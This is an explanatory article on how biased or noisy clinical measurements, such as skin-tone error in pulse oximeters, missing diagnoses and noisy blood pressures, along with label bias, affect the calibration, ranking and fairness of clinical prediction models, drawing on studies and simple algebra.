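# How biased measurements and scores affect clinical prediction models

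## From a patient's measurement to a model's prediction

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of a diagnosis or of a later event, such as death in hospital or readmission. Some models are short equations with half a dozen inputs. Others come from machine learning, in which software estimates how much weight to give each input using data from thousands of past patients. The inputs include oxygen readings, laboratory values, severity scores, recorded histories and clinicians' notes, and several are less accurate for some racial or social groups than for others. Whether that inaccuracy affects the prediction depends on the kind of error, how the developers built the model and what outcome they chose to predict.

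Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 69% of US hospitals used models of this kind in 2025, based on survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. The most common predictive use was forecasting how inpatients will fare, which about seven in ten hospitals reported. The survey question covered both machine learning and older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which grades how ill intensive-care patients are.

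Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, had reported that 66% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023 and 71% in 2024, but they counted only models built into the electronic health record and left out hospitals that answered "don't know". Richwine and colleagues counted those hospitals as non-users, so the two papers' figures do not form a trend. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had predictive models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among hospitals with models, 74% had checked at least some of them for bias, 57% had checked all or most, and 21% did not know.

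### One patient's data, step by step

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with dark skin arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A nurse clips a pulse oximeter to her finger. The device shines red and infrared light through the fingertip and uses how much of each the blood absorbs to estimate the percentage of her hemoglobin that carries oxygen. This estimate is called the SpO2. A laboratory machine measures the reference value, the SaO2, in blood from an artery. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the SpO2 can be higher than the SaO2. The SpO2 then goes into her record with a time stamp, but usually with nothing about her skin, cold hands or movement, so people who use the record later can't tell whether the reading was reliable.

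The laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and an equation converts it into an estimate of kidney function. Both the assay and the equation can be inaccurate. Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, note that a long-used version of the equation included a correction for race that overestimated kidney function in Black patients. If nobody orders a test, the patient's record has no result.

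When a doctor asks about past illnesses, the patient's answer depends on what earlier doctors looked for. A woman who has seldom seen a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. Anything the doctor leaves out of the note never reaches the diagnosis codes that staff draw from it, or any software that processes the text.

Some of these values go into a score. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) runs from 0 to 24 and adds up points for failure in each of six organ systems. An error in an oxygen or laboratory value can change the points, and when a value is missing, software commonly treats it as normal and adds no points. A prediction model takes the score, and perhaps the raw values behind it, and returns a predicted risk, such as a 22% risk of death in hospital.

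The last step is to turn the probability into an action, usually by comparing it with a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be based on the harms of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act when needed. For a suspected ovarian tumor, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one on a patient with cancer. An input error of a given size does the most harm to patients near the threshold, because it changes what the clinician does only for them.

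UTICalc, a calculator that clinicians use for urinary infections in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months, illustrates the whole chain from measurement to prediction. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The 2022 version uses six yes-or-no facts, including whether the child has a fever above 39°C and whether they have had a urinary infection before. If the estimated risk is 2% or more, it recommends collecting a urine sample by catheter. A second model adds the urine results and recommends antibiotics if the risk is 5% or more. If a previous infection is missing from the record, a child's estimated risk could fall from just above 2% to just below, and clinicians would then not collect the urine sample that would have exposed the mistake.

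Treatment also changes the data later used to evaluate the model. If a high predicted risk prompts effective treatment, fewer of those patients die, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment. Treatment's effect on the evaluation becomes a fairness problem when one group receives the treatment more often than another at the same risk.

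### Errors in features and errors in labels

A model's inputs are its *features*, and the outcome developers train it to predict is its *label*. For the woman in the emergency department, the SpO2, the creatinine and the recorded history are features, and death in hospital is the label.

A model input has *feature bias* when its errors differ between groups of patients in average size or spread, or when its values are missing more often in some groups than in others. Epidemiologists call this differential measurement error. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces it to measurement processes and data quality that vary across groups. *Label bias* is a mismatch between the outcome a model predicts and the outcome that matters, when that mismatch differs between groups. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) discusses this as "label choice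 bias".

Diabetes prediction offers a clear example of label bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes, when the outcome of interest is whether the patient has the disease. The model underestimated true risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. Extra inputs could not help much because the model was trained on the wrong target. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that adding inputs can even worsen the prediction of medical need while improving the prediction of a stand-in, such as medical spending. One widely used care-management algorithm predicted cost as a stand-in for need.

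The same field can be a label in one model and a feature in another. A recorded diabetes diagnosis, the label in that example, can be a feature in a model of heart disease.

Feature bias comes in four forms, each causing a different kind of harm. The simplest is a constant offset, where readings in one group are too high or too low by about the same amount. Pulse oximeters have a nearly constant offset. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, found that readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. A constant offset doesn't change how patients rank within the group, so it causes harm when decisions depend on a fixed cut-off.

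Greater random error makes measurements noisier but does not shift them systematically up or down. Suppose one patient's record holds the average of four clinic blood pressures, and another's holds a single reading from an emergency department. If the errors are independent, the average has half the random error of the single reading. Blood pressures are therefore noisier in a group with fewer clinic visits. This noise ranks some healthy patients above sick ones, and subtracting a constant does not correct the order.

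Values can also be missing more often in one group, as in the example of undiagnosed diabetes. Most models treat the absence of a diagnosis code as the absence of the disease, so developers cannot see that a diagnosis is missing the way they can see a blank laboratory value.

Finally, a score can inherit error from its components. The breathing part of the SOFA score requires oxygen measured in arterial blood, but some versions substitute SpO2 when no arterial sample is available. An SpO2 reading that is too high then lowers the patient's score, and a model that uses the total cannot separate the oximeter's error from the state of the other five organ systems.

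### Recall, calibration and AUROC

Studies of whether such errors matter often use three measures. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and the outcome's actual rate, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. Neher and Wolfson write this condition within a group z as E[Y | ŝ = s, Z = z] = s, where Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, and ŝ is the predicted risk. *AUROC* is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

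The table shows ten invented patients, five in each group. The model flags anyone with a predicted risk of death of 30% or more. Each predicted risk in group B is half its counterpart in group A, as might happen if an input made group B look healthier than it is.

| | Group A, predicted risk | Group B, predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 80% (flagged) | 40% (flagged) |
| Survived | 50% (flagged) | 25% |
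| Died | 44% (flagged) | 22% |
| Survived | 16% | 8% |
| Survived | 10% | 5% |
| **AUROC** | 5 of 6 pairs, 0.83 | 5 of 6 pairs, 0.83 |
| **Recall** | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Average predicted risk** | 40% | 20% |
| **Share who died** | 40% | 40% |

Each group has two deaths and three survivors, which makes six pairs, and in both groups the model ranks five of the six correctly. AUROC depends only on order, and halving every number leaves the order alone. Van Calster and colleagues make the point with a harsher case: dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged while no patient at all reached the threshold for surgery. In the table the damage appears in recall, because the group B patient at 22% dies without a flag, and in calibration, because the average prediction for group B is 20 percentage points too low. (Five patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice.)

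The gap also appears when patients are compared across groups. A group A patient who died outranks a group B survivor in all six possible pairs, while a group B patient who died outranks a group A survivor in only four. Kallus and Zhou (2019) proposed this comparison in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* and tried it on data from the Framingham heart study. Their model's AUROC was 0.768 for both men and women, but it ranked a man who developed heart disease above a woman who did not with probability 0.795, and a woman who developed it above a man who did not with probability 0.737. Part of such a gap can be legitimate, since a sound model gives higher scores to a group with more disease. Still, equal AUROCs are weak evidence that a model serves two groups equally well, and *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) therefore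 warns against using the comparison as a test of fairness.

A calibrated model can still be useless for telling which patients are at higher risk. For example, if the model gave everyone in group A a risk of 40%, it would match the group's death rate exactly but would not distinguish between patients. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how a lender could exploit this by using calibrated but deliberately coarse scores to turn down creditworthy Black applicants.

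Equal recall also does not guarantee equal results for patients. When UTICalc's developers replaced race with two clinical inputs, the gap in recall between Black and other children shrank. Anderson and colleagues then compared both versions using a decision tree that assigned values to the consequences. Recommendations about catheters changed for many children, but expected utility fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499, and the difference in utility between the racial groups did not change significantly. These utilities are based on dollar costs to insurers and patients, so valuing a missed infection differently might change the result.

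### Race, skin tone and ancestry

To compare groups, researchers must decide who belongs to each, and most studies use the race in the hospital record. Race is a social category whose definitions, as Were and colleagues point out, differ between countries and change over time; the US government recently added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its list. Ancestry concerns the populations from which a person's genes descend. *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, an analysis of 230,016 American genomes, found gradients rather than discrete clusters within self-identified racial and ethnic groups. Skin tone is a physical property of the skin at a particular place on the body, and it varies widely among people who report the same race.

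Whether skin tone or recorded race matters more depends on the error. Skin pigment affects the light an oximeter uses, so skin tone is the relevant variable and race is a rough proxy for it. A missing diagnosis has more to do with patients' access to doctors and how doctors treat them, so recorded race may be closer to the cause than any measurement of skin.

Researchers have mostly used race as a proxy for skin tone because race was the data they had. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals neither measure pigmentation routinely nor record it consistently. Of the 23 oximeter studies in the review *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, 19 classified patients by race, ethnicity or both, and four by skin tone. Measuring skin tone properly takes work. For *Skin tone and clinical dataset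 from a prospective trial*, Hao, Matos and colleagues (2026) sent two trained staff to each bedside. With the blinds shut, the staff took readings at 16 places on the body using visual scales, light-measuring instruments and phone cameras. The team screened 1,119 inpatients and ended with 128.

A study that measures skin color directly is still weak evidence if few of its patients have dark skin. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a single-hospital study that graded skin color directly, found no clinically significant difference in accuracy, but 90% of its measurements came from patients with lighter scores. Martin and colleagues over-sampled people with darker skin and measured skin color with a spectrophotometer, so their result is stronger evidence.

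Recorded race also contains errors. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) deals with clinical data in which race is missing or unreliable and analysts must estimate it from surnames and addresses. Putting patients in the wrong group can distort the apparent gap between groups, so auditors may misjudge a model before they examine its inputs.

### Trained on the error, or fed it

A biased input affects a model differently depending on whether it enters during training or afterwards. England's home-monitoring scheme for covid-19 told patients to seek medical help at an SpO2 of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. These thresholds are fixed, so they can't adjust for an oximeter that reads a percentage point too high, and some patients who should seek help would stay home. The same problem arises when a hospital feeds inaccurate measurements into a finished model whose weights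 were learned from accurate ones.

A model trained on biased measurements can learn to compensate for the bias if its features include group membership. Suppose readings run two points high in group B, so that group B patients at 94% die as often as group A patients at 92%. Without group membership, the model would predict the same risk for everyone at 94%, which would be too low for group B and too high for group A. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues for this reason that feature bias is often fairly easy to handle, by including group membership or fitting separate models, provided that the label is accurate. It calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

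The remedy also assumes that the error stays the same after training, which may not hold if a hospital changes its oximeters or buys its model from elsewhere. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with predictive models, 74% had some from the company that supplies their electronic record, 68% had some from other outside developers, and 55% had built or adapted their own. Many patients therefore get predictions from models whose developers never saw their hospital's measurements.

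## What mathematics predicts when an input is mismeasured

### A constant offset

When a hospital buys a finished model, the formula is fixed, so simple arithmetic gives the effect of a wrong reading. Many clinical risk equations are logistic models. A logistic model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. It then converts the log-odds to p.

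Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on SpO2 is −0.10. Each extra point of saturation lowers the predicted log-odds of death by 0.10, so an oximeter that reads 3 points too high lowers them by 0.3. For a patient whose accurate reading would give a 20% risk, the log-odds fall from −1.386 to −1.686, and the predicted risk falls to about 15.6%. If the hospital flags patients at 15%, it still flags her, but with the same oximeter error it misses patients whose accurate readings would give a risk between 15% and about 19%.

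Three points is a large error. Martin and colleagues found average differences of 0.6 to 1.5 points between patients with darker and lighter skin, which would lower the 20% to between 19.1% and 17.7%.

As the previous section explained, a model trained on the biased readings can compensate if its inputs include each patient's group. In a logistic model, the correction is a single constant. If the reading W is 3 points above the true saturation S in group B, then −0.10 × S equals −0.10 × W + 0.3, so the model keeps its weight on SpO2 and adds 0.3 to the log-odds of everyone in that group. If every patient's reading were 3 points high, a new intercept (the constant in the formula) would correct the error without group as an input.

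Without group membership, the model has only one intercept for two groups that need different ones. If the weight stays at −0.10 and the groups are equal in size, patients whose true risk is 20% get predictions of about 17.7% in group B and 22.5% in group A. If group B makes up only a tenth of patients, the predictions are about 16.0% and 20.5%, so the error per patient is much larger in the smaller group. In both cases the average prediction across all patients is about right, so a calibration check that pools the groups would miss the problem.

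The repair also depends on accurate group records. If a fifth of the patients recorded as group B belong to group A, the average offset among all patients recorded as B is 2.4 points, and the fitted correction falls from 0.3 to about 0.24. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) covers the general case, in which analysts infer race from proxies. Each estimated group effect is then a weighted mixture of the true effects, and the estimated gaps shrink toward the majority group even when the proxy is right for most people.

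Even perfect records of race would leave some error, because skin tone varies within a race. A correction of 0.3 is right for a patient whose oximeter reads 3 points high, but it is 0.2 too large for one whose oximeter reads 1 point high and 0.2 too small for one whose oximeter reads 5 points high.

Simulations confirm that a constant offset mostly damages calibration. *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation* (Rosella, Corey and colleagues, 2012) tested a model that predicts diabetes from body mass index, using misreported heights and weights. With accurate data, 97% of the simulated samples passed a standard calibration test. When men understated their weight by 1.5 kg, 73% passed, and at 3 kg, 7% did. Even the most extreme misreporting lowered AUROC by no more than 0.01.

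### Random error flattens the slope

Random error acts differently, and the simplest case needs only a few lines of algebra. Let z be a patient's true value and let the outcome be y = βz + α. The record holds x = z + u, where the error u averages zero and has nothing to do with z. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. Least squares, the usual way to fit a straight line, gives a slope equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Because u is unrelated to z, it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β × Var(z), but it does add to the variance of x. The fitted slope is therefore

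β × Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)).

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any error, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one, an effect called *attenuation*. Very high readings are partly high by chance, so the best prediction from such a reading is closer to the average than it would be if the reading were exact. The fitted line still passes through the averages of x and y, so its intercept moves to α + (β − fitted slope) × the average of z.

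In the previous section's example, one patient's record holds the average of four clinic blood pressure readings and another's holds a single reading. Suppose true pressures have a standard deviation of 15 and the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 225 and 100, so the slope in a model trained on single readings is 225/325, or 69%, of the true slope. Averaging four readings cuts the error variance to 25, which raises the slope to 90% of the true one. If one group mostly has single readings and the other mostly has averages, a model with one slope for everyone gives too much weight to the first group's readings and too little to the second's.

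### Equal noise, unequal errors

Random error can make predictions worse for one group even when neither group has more of it. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that this happens whenever the groups have different average true values. They assumed unlimited training data, accurate labels, the same true linear relation in both groups and the same noise for every individual.

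The reason is the flattened line. It is right at the overall average, too low above it and too high below it. A group whose average is above the population's therefore gets predictions that are too low. Write k for the noise share, Var(u)/(Var(z) + Var(u)), and Δμ for the difference between the groups' average true values. The residual is the true outcome minus the prediction. With a single input, Proposition 1 puts the gap between the groups' average residuals at

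|k × β × Δμ|.

The gap in average squared error depends on two more things, the difference between the groups' variances (Δv) and their shares of the population (P₁ and P₀):

|k²β²Δv − (P₁ − P₀)(kβΔμ)²|.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with two groups whose true values average 1 and 4, with variances 0.5 and 1. The noise variance is 1, and the outcome equals the true value. They describe the group with mean 4 as twice as large as the other, but their numbers are correct only if the group with mean 1 is twice as large. With those sizes, the average variance within groups is 2/3 and the variance between them is 2, for a total of 8/3. The fitted slope is (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11, and the intercept is 6/11.

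At a true value of 1, the average prediction is 14/11, which is 3/11 too high. At a true value of 4, it is 38/11, which is 6/11 too low. The two errors therefore differ by 9/11. If the true value stood for severity of illness, the model would underestimate severity in the sicker group, even though that group's measurements were no worse than the other group's. The average squared error would also be larger in the sicker group, at 0.90 compared with 0.64.

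Proposition 2 covers a model that takes each person's group as an input. In the example, the slope falls to 2/5 because only the variation within groups now counts as signal, and the model adds 9/5 to every prediction in the group with mean 4. The average residual becomes zero in both groups, and squared error drops in both, to 0.34 and 0.52.

The drawback of including group membership is that the model treats similar individuals differently. For two people with a true value of 2.5, one from each group, the model without group membership predicts 2.36 on average. The model with it predicts 1.6 for the person from the lower group and 3.4 for the person from the higher one. Both of these predictions are off by 0.9, in opposite directions, because the model uses the group's average as evidence about the individual.

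Correcting for a constant offset does not have this drawback. In the oximeter example, adding 0.3 for group B gives patients with the same true saturation the same prediction. But the fitted coefficient could be identical in the two cases, so the model's output can't show whether the group term is correcting an offset or compensating for noise. Defending a group term as a correction for measurement error therefore requires outside evidence about the error, such as paired readings from an accurate device.

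People can disagree about how much the unequal treatment matters. The clinician never sees the true value, and the group term makes predictions more accurate on average among patients with the same reading. But the term may leave a patient worse off if she is much healthier or sicker than the rest of her group. Khani and Liang themselves note objections to comparing a person with an imagined counterpart of another race, since race shapes much of what happens to someone from birth.

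Group terms can also go out of date. Suppose the average in the higher group falls from 4 to 1, so that the groups become alike. The model without group membership immediately has the same average residual in both groups, though it still predicts 3/11 too high for everyone. The model with group membership now predicts 9/5 too high for one group and is right for the other. Retraining shrinks this gap gradually, with about 1/(K + 1) of it remaining after K new batches of data, each as large as the original.

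Khani and Liang then added noise to three real datasets, on crime in US communities, law students' grades and school pupils' grades. When the models were not given group membership, the gap in average residuals grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were already almost the same. None of the data were clinical, and the true relations were not exactly linear, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size in medicine.

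### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's output to match observed outcomes. The usual method replaces the model's log-odds L with a + b × L, where analysts estimate a and b from local patients. This can undo an offset in one input, which shifts L by a constant, but it cannot undo random error, because it keeps patients in the same order even where the noise has misranked them.

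A formula for AUROC makes the difference plain. If an input follows a bell curve both in patients who have the outcome and in those who don't, then

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the two averages, v₁ and v₀ are the variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An offset adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out. Noise adds to both variances and brings the AUROC closer to 0.5. With averages one unit apart and variances of 1, the AUROC is 0.76. Noise with a variance of 1 cuts it to 0.69. (An offset in only one group can still put patients from different groups in the wrong order.)

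Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated moving a logistic model between places that measure an input differently. They ran 432 scenarios, with 2,000 patients to develop each model and 2,000 to test it. The model stayed calibrated when measurement was equally noisy in both places. When measurement was noisier at the second place, average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.66 in the basic one-input scenarios, and the predictions were far too extreme. The median calibration slope, b in the recalibration formula, was 0.38, when it should be 1.

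Moving the model to a place with more precise measurements also harmed its calibration. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the calibration slope was about 3.1, meaning that predictions were much too close to the average. Noise in the development data had flattened the model's coefficient, so the model gave the more precise readings too little weight. A hospital that replaces its oximeters with more precise ones may therefore need to recalibrate its models.

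Small amounts of random error do little harm. Rosella and colleagues described random error by the share of the observed variance that is real, the same fraction that appears in the attenuation formula. When this share was above 0.8 for both height and weight, AUROC fell by less than 0.02. Under the most severe error they simulated, AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.55 for men and from 0.72 to 0.63 for women.

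| Error in one input | What repairs the predictions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset for everyone | New intercept | Nothing |
| Offset in one group | Separate intercept for each group | Nothing, if group records are accurate and the offset is constant |
| Readings stretched or compressed in one group | Separate intercept and separate weight on that input for the group | Nothing, if the distortion follows a straight line |
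| Same random error for everyone | Retraining restores overall calibration, and a group term evens out average error | Poorer ranking in both groups |
| More random error in one group | Separate intercept and weight restore that group's calibration | Poorer ranking, especially in the noisier group |

When a model has several inputs, ordinary recalibration is not enough to correct for compressed readings in one of them. Multiplying the whole score by b would correct the weight on the faulty input but distort the weights on the accurate ones. Developers have to let the model weight the faulty input differently in each group, which statisticians call an interaction. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from criminal justice. Where police arrest Black people more often for the same drug offenses, a model could learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants.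 In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found the pattern in the last row of the table in family-history data. Race terms improved calibration but barely changed AUROC.

Separate terms or models also need enough data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that in preliminary tests, fitting a separate model for each group increased errors in both, because each model was trained on fewer records.

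In their theory, adding training records does not reduce noise, which is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Noise is one of three parts of a group's prediction error. The other two come from a model form too rigid to fit the group and from the limited training sample. As the number of training records n grows, they expect the error to follow αn^(−β) + δ (this β is unrelated to the slope above). The first term shrinks toward zero, but δ, which includes the noise, stays the same. They prove that if the noise differs between two groups, giving the groups equal error requires either collecting more information or using a model that predicts less well than it could.

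In the blood pressure example, the best linear model uses a separate slope for each group. Even then, measurement error adds about three times as much unexplained variance with single readings as with averages of four. Discarding three of the four readings would equalize the groups, but only by making predictions worse for one of them. Taking more readings from the other group would improve its predictions.

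Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care. More training records narrowed some of the gaps between ethnic groups, and the errors appeared to level off. In patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the groups. Because noise is very hard to estimate with thousands of inputs, the experiment does not show how much this range would narrow with better notes.

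### When another input makes up for the bad one

Most clinical models have many inputs, and some of them carry overlapping information. For example, a patient who is short of oxygen often breathes fast, so respiratory rate carries some of the information lost when SpO2 is mismeasured.

Suppose the outcome depends only on z₁, but the recorded value is z₁ plus random noise with the same variance as z₁. A least-squares model that uses only this noisy reading gives it a weight of 0.5 instead of 1 and leaves half of the variance in the outcome unexplained. If the model also includes z₂, an accurately measured input that has a correlation of 0.8 with z₁ but no effect of its own, the weights become 0.26 for the noisy reading and 0.59 for z₂. The unexplained share falls to 26%.

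The prediction improves, but the weights become misleading. *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (2021) states that error in one input can inflate the estimated effects of other inputs measured without error, contrary to the common belief that it only weakens the estimated effect of the mismeasured input. A reader of the model above might wrongly conclude that z₂ matters more than z₁.

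The model must be retrained to compensate in this way, because recalibration doesn't change the relative weights of the inputs. The second input must also not share the first one's error. Skin pigment biases two oximeter readings from the same finger in the same way, so averaging them reduces random error but not the bias. Luijken and colleagues found that models with two inputs performed better in a new setting when it measured one of the inputs in the same way as the original setting.

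Group membership corresponds to z₂ in Khani and Liang's example. It has no effect on the outcome, but the model gives it weight because it correlates with the true value of the mismeasured input and is measured without noise. If developers add accurate clinical inputs that carry the same information, the model should give group membership less weight.

### Beyond straight lines and simple noise

Khani and Liang's propositions concern linear predictions and average error, but clinicians usually act on a threshold. Noise can then cause unequal treatment even when predictions are perfectly calibrated in each group. In the example of the two sets of blood pressures, suppose that both groups have the same true pressures and that risk rises in a straight line with pressure. Suppose also that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least as high as the true risk of someone whose pressure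 is two standard deviations above average. With perfect measurement, they would treat 2.3% of each group. With averages of four readings they would treat about 1.8%, and with single readings about 0.8%, because noisier data bunch the predictions closer to the average. If the threshold were below the average, the noisier group would get more treatment instead.

Setting cut-offs by a fairness rule does not generally solve this. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyzes cut-offs chosen to equalize selection rates or error rates between two groups when one group's features are mismeasured. The cut-offs no longer achieve the intended equality, except in special cases, such as when the errors affect only people with the outcome or only those without it.

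When the relation between the true value and the outcome is curved, the gap between two groups' best predictions can change with the reading. Khani and Liang give the example y = z³ + 5z², with measurement noise of variance 1 and two groups whose true values average 1 and 3, each with variance 1. For a reading of 0, the best prediction is about 5 in the first group and 19 in the second. For a reading of 2, it is about 19 and 53. The gap more than doubles, so adding a constant for one group cannot correct for it at both readings. A flexible machine-learning model that knows the group could learn both curves, given enough patients in each group.

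The logistic curve causes a milder version of this problem. Rosella and colleagues had expected random error to leave the average predicted risk unchanged, but it rose by up to 0.99 percentage points in men, or about 90 extra predicted cases of diabetes among 9,177 men. When risks are low, the logistic curve bends upward, so an error that raises the log-odds increases the predicted risk more than an equal error in the other direction reduces it.

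Corrections that are exact for linear models are therefore only approximate for logistic models. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) discusses one such correction, which replaces each reading with the expected true value. The remaining bias is small if the input has a modest association with the outcome, the measurement error is small, or the outcome is rare. These conditions hold for many screening models, but perhaps not for models that predict deaths in intensive care.

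For more complex software there may be no general rule. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) simulated several kinds of data bias, including extra variance and shifted averages in one group's features, and tested four programs that search for unusual records on the data. All four became unfair under some of the distortions, but the distortions that affected them most varied by program.

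The simple theory also assumes that the error does not depend on the true value. Suppose an oximeter reads 1 point high at a true saturation of 96% and 4 points high at 86%. If most patients are near 96%, a group term will correct for about 1 point. After that correction, the sickest patients' readings will still be about 3 points too high, and their log-odds will be about 0.3 too low in the logistic model from the start of this section. A separate weight on SpO2 for the group would fix this, but developers need enough patients with low saturations to estimate it.

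The assumption that measurement error is unrelated to the true value always fails for yes-or-no inputs, because the true value determines which error is possible. For example, a diagnosis can be missed only if the patient has the disease and falsely recorded only if the patient doesn't.

Measurement error can even depend on the outcome, for instance when doctors measure more carefully in patients they are worried about. Luijken and colleagues simulated a model developed on data in which the input was measured more precisely in patients who went on to have the outcome. Its AUROC was 0.73 in the development data, but part of that apparent accuracy came from the difference in precision. When the input was measured equally precisely for everyone, the AUROC fell to 0.71 and the predictions were too extreme.

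## Experiments that swap a biased measurement for an accurate one

According to the algebra, a constant offset in one input should damage calibration, and recall at a fixed threshold, while leaving AUROC nearly unchanged. Other inputs should be able to make up for part of the error. To test this on real patients, researchers need two readings of the same quantity taken at nearly the same time, one from the biased device and one from an accurate one. They can then build two models that differ only in which reading they use. Blood oxygen suits this experiment well because intensive-care staff often draw arterial blood from patients who are wearing a pulse oximeter.

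### How a pulse oximeter works

Hemoglobin changes color when it gives up its oxygen, absorbing more red light and less infrared. The oximeter shines red light (660 nanometers) and infrared light (940 nanometers) through the fingertip, and a sensor measures how much of each gets through.

Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, so the device uses the pulse to single out arterial blood. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, and the light reaching the sensor dips slightly and recovers. The rest of the finger absorbs a nearly constant amount. For each color, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then it divides the red result by the infrared result:

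R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

A stored calibration table converts R into a saturation. Manufacturers make the table by having volunteers breathe low-oxygen air and matching R to the saturation of their arterial blood. A common textbook approximation is SpO2 = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.4 gives 100% and an R of 0.8 gives 90%. An error of 0.04 in R changes the reading by one percentage point.

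In an ideal device, skin color would not affect the reading. Melanin, the main skin pigment, blocks the same fraction of the light throughout the heartbeat, so it shrinks the pulsing and steady parts equally and cancels out of the ratio. But real devices emit a band of wavelengths around each color, and melanin absorbs more at the shorter end of the red band. One proposed explanation of the bias is that the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength, which hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. That would lower R and raise the reading. The error would also grow as saturation falls, because the blood then contains more hemoglobin without oxygen.

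Dark skin also lets less light through, which leaves a weaker signal and more random error. The choice of volunteers may matter too, because the calibration table is built from their blood samples and may fit other people less well. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* that oximeters were not originally validated on a diverse population.

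### How often a normal reading hides low oxygen

Overestimates are most dangerous when they conceal a shortage of oxygen. Researchers call this *hidden hypoxemia*, or occult hypoxemia, and usually define it as an SaO2 below 88% in a patient whose SpO2 looks acceptable. Sjoding and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2020 by comparing the two measurements in two groups of seriously ill patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, hidden hypoxemia was almost three times as common among Black patients as among white patients in both groups, according to *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021).

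Larger studies have found smaller ratios between the rates for Black and white patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) examined 30,039 pairs of readings from general wards in US Veterans Affairs hospitals. When the oximeter showed 92% or more, arterial saturation was below 88% in 19.6% of pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of pairs from white patients. Wong and colleagues used the first pair from each of 87,971 hospital stays, mostly in intensive care, and counted any oximeter reading of 88% or more as acceptable. They found hidden hypoxemia in 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of white patients.

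The overall rates differ so much partly because the studies used different cut-offs and patients. Ward doctors rarely order an arterial blood test, so the patients who get one are unusual, as discussed in a later section.

Differences in illness explained almost none of the racial gap in the Veterans Affairs data. After Valbuena and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and diagnosis, the gap was still 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.3). White patients in the sample had more chronic lung disease than Black patients, 57% compared with 43%. Changes in oxygen levels between the two readings did not explain the gap either. It was 4.0 points when the readings were up to ten minutes apart, 3.7 points within five minutes and 4.6 points within two.

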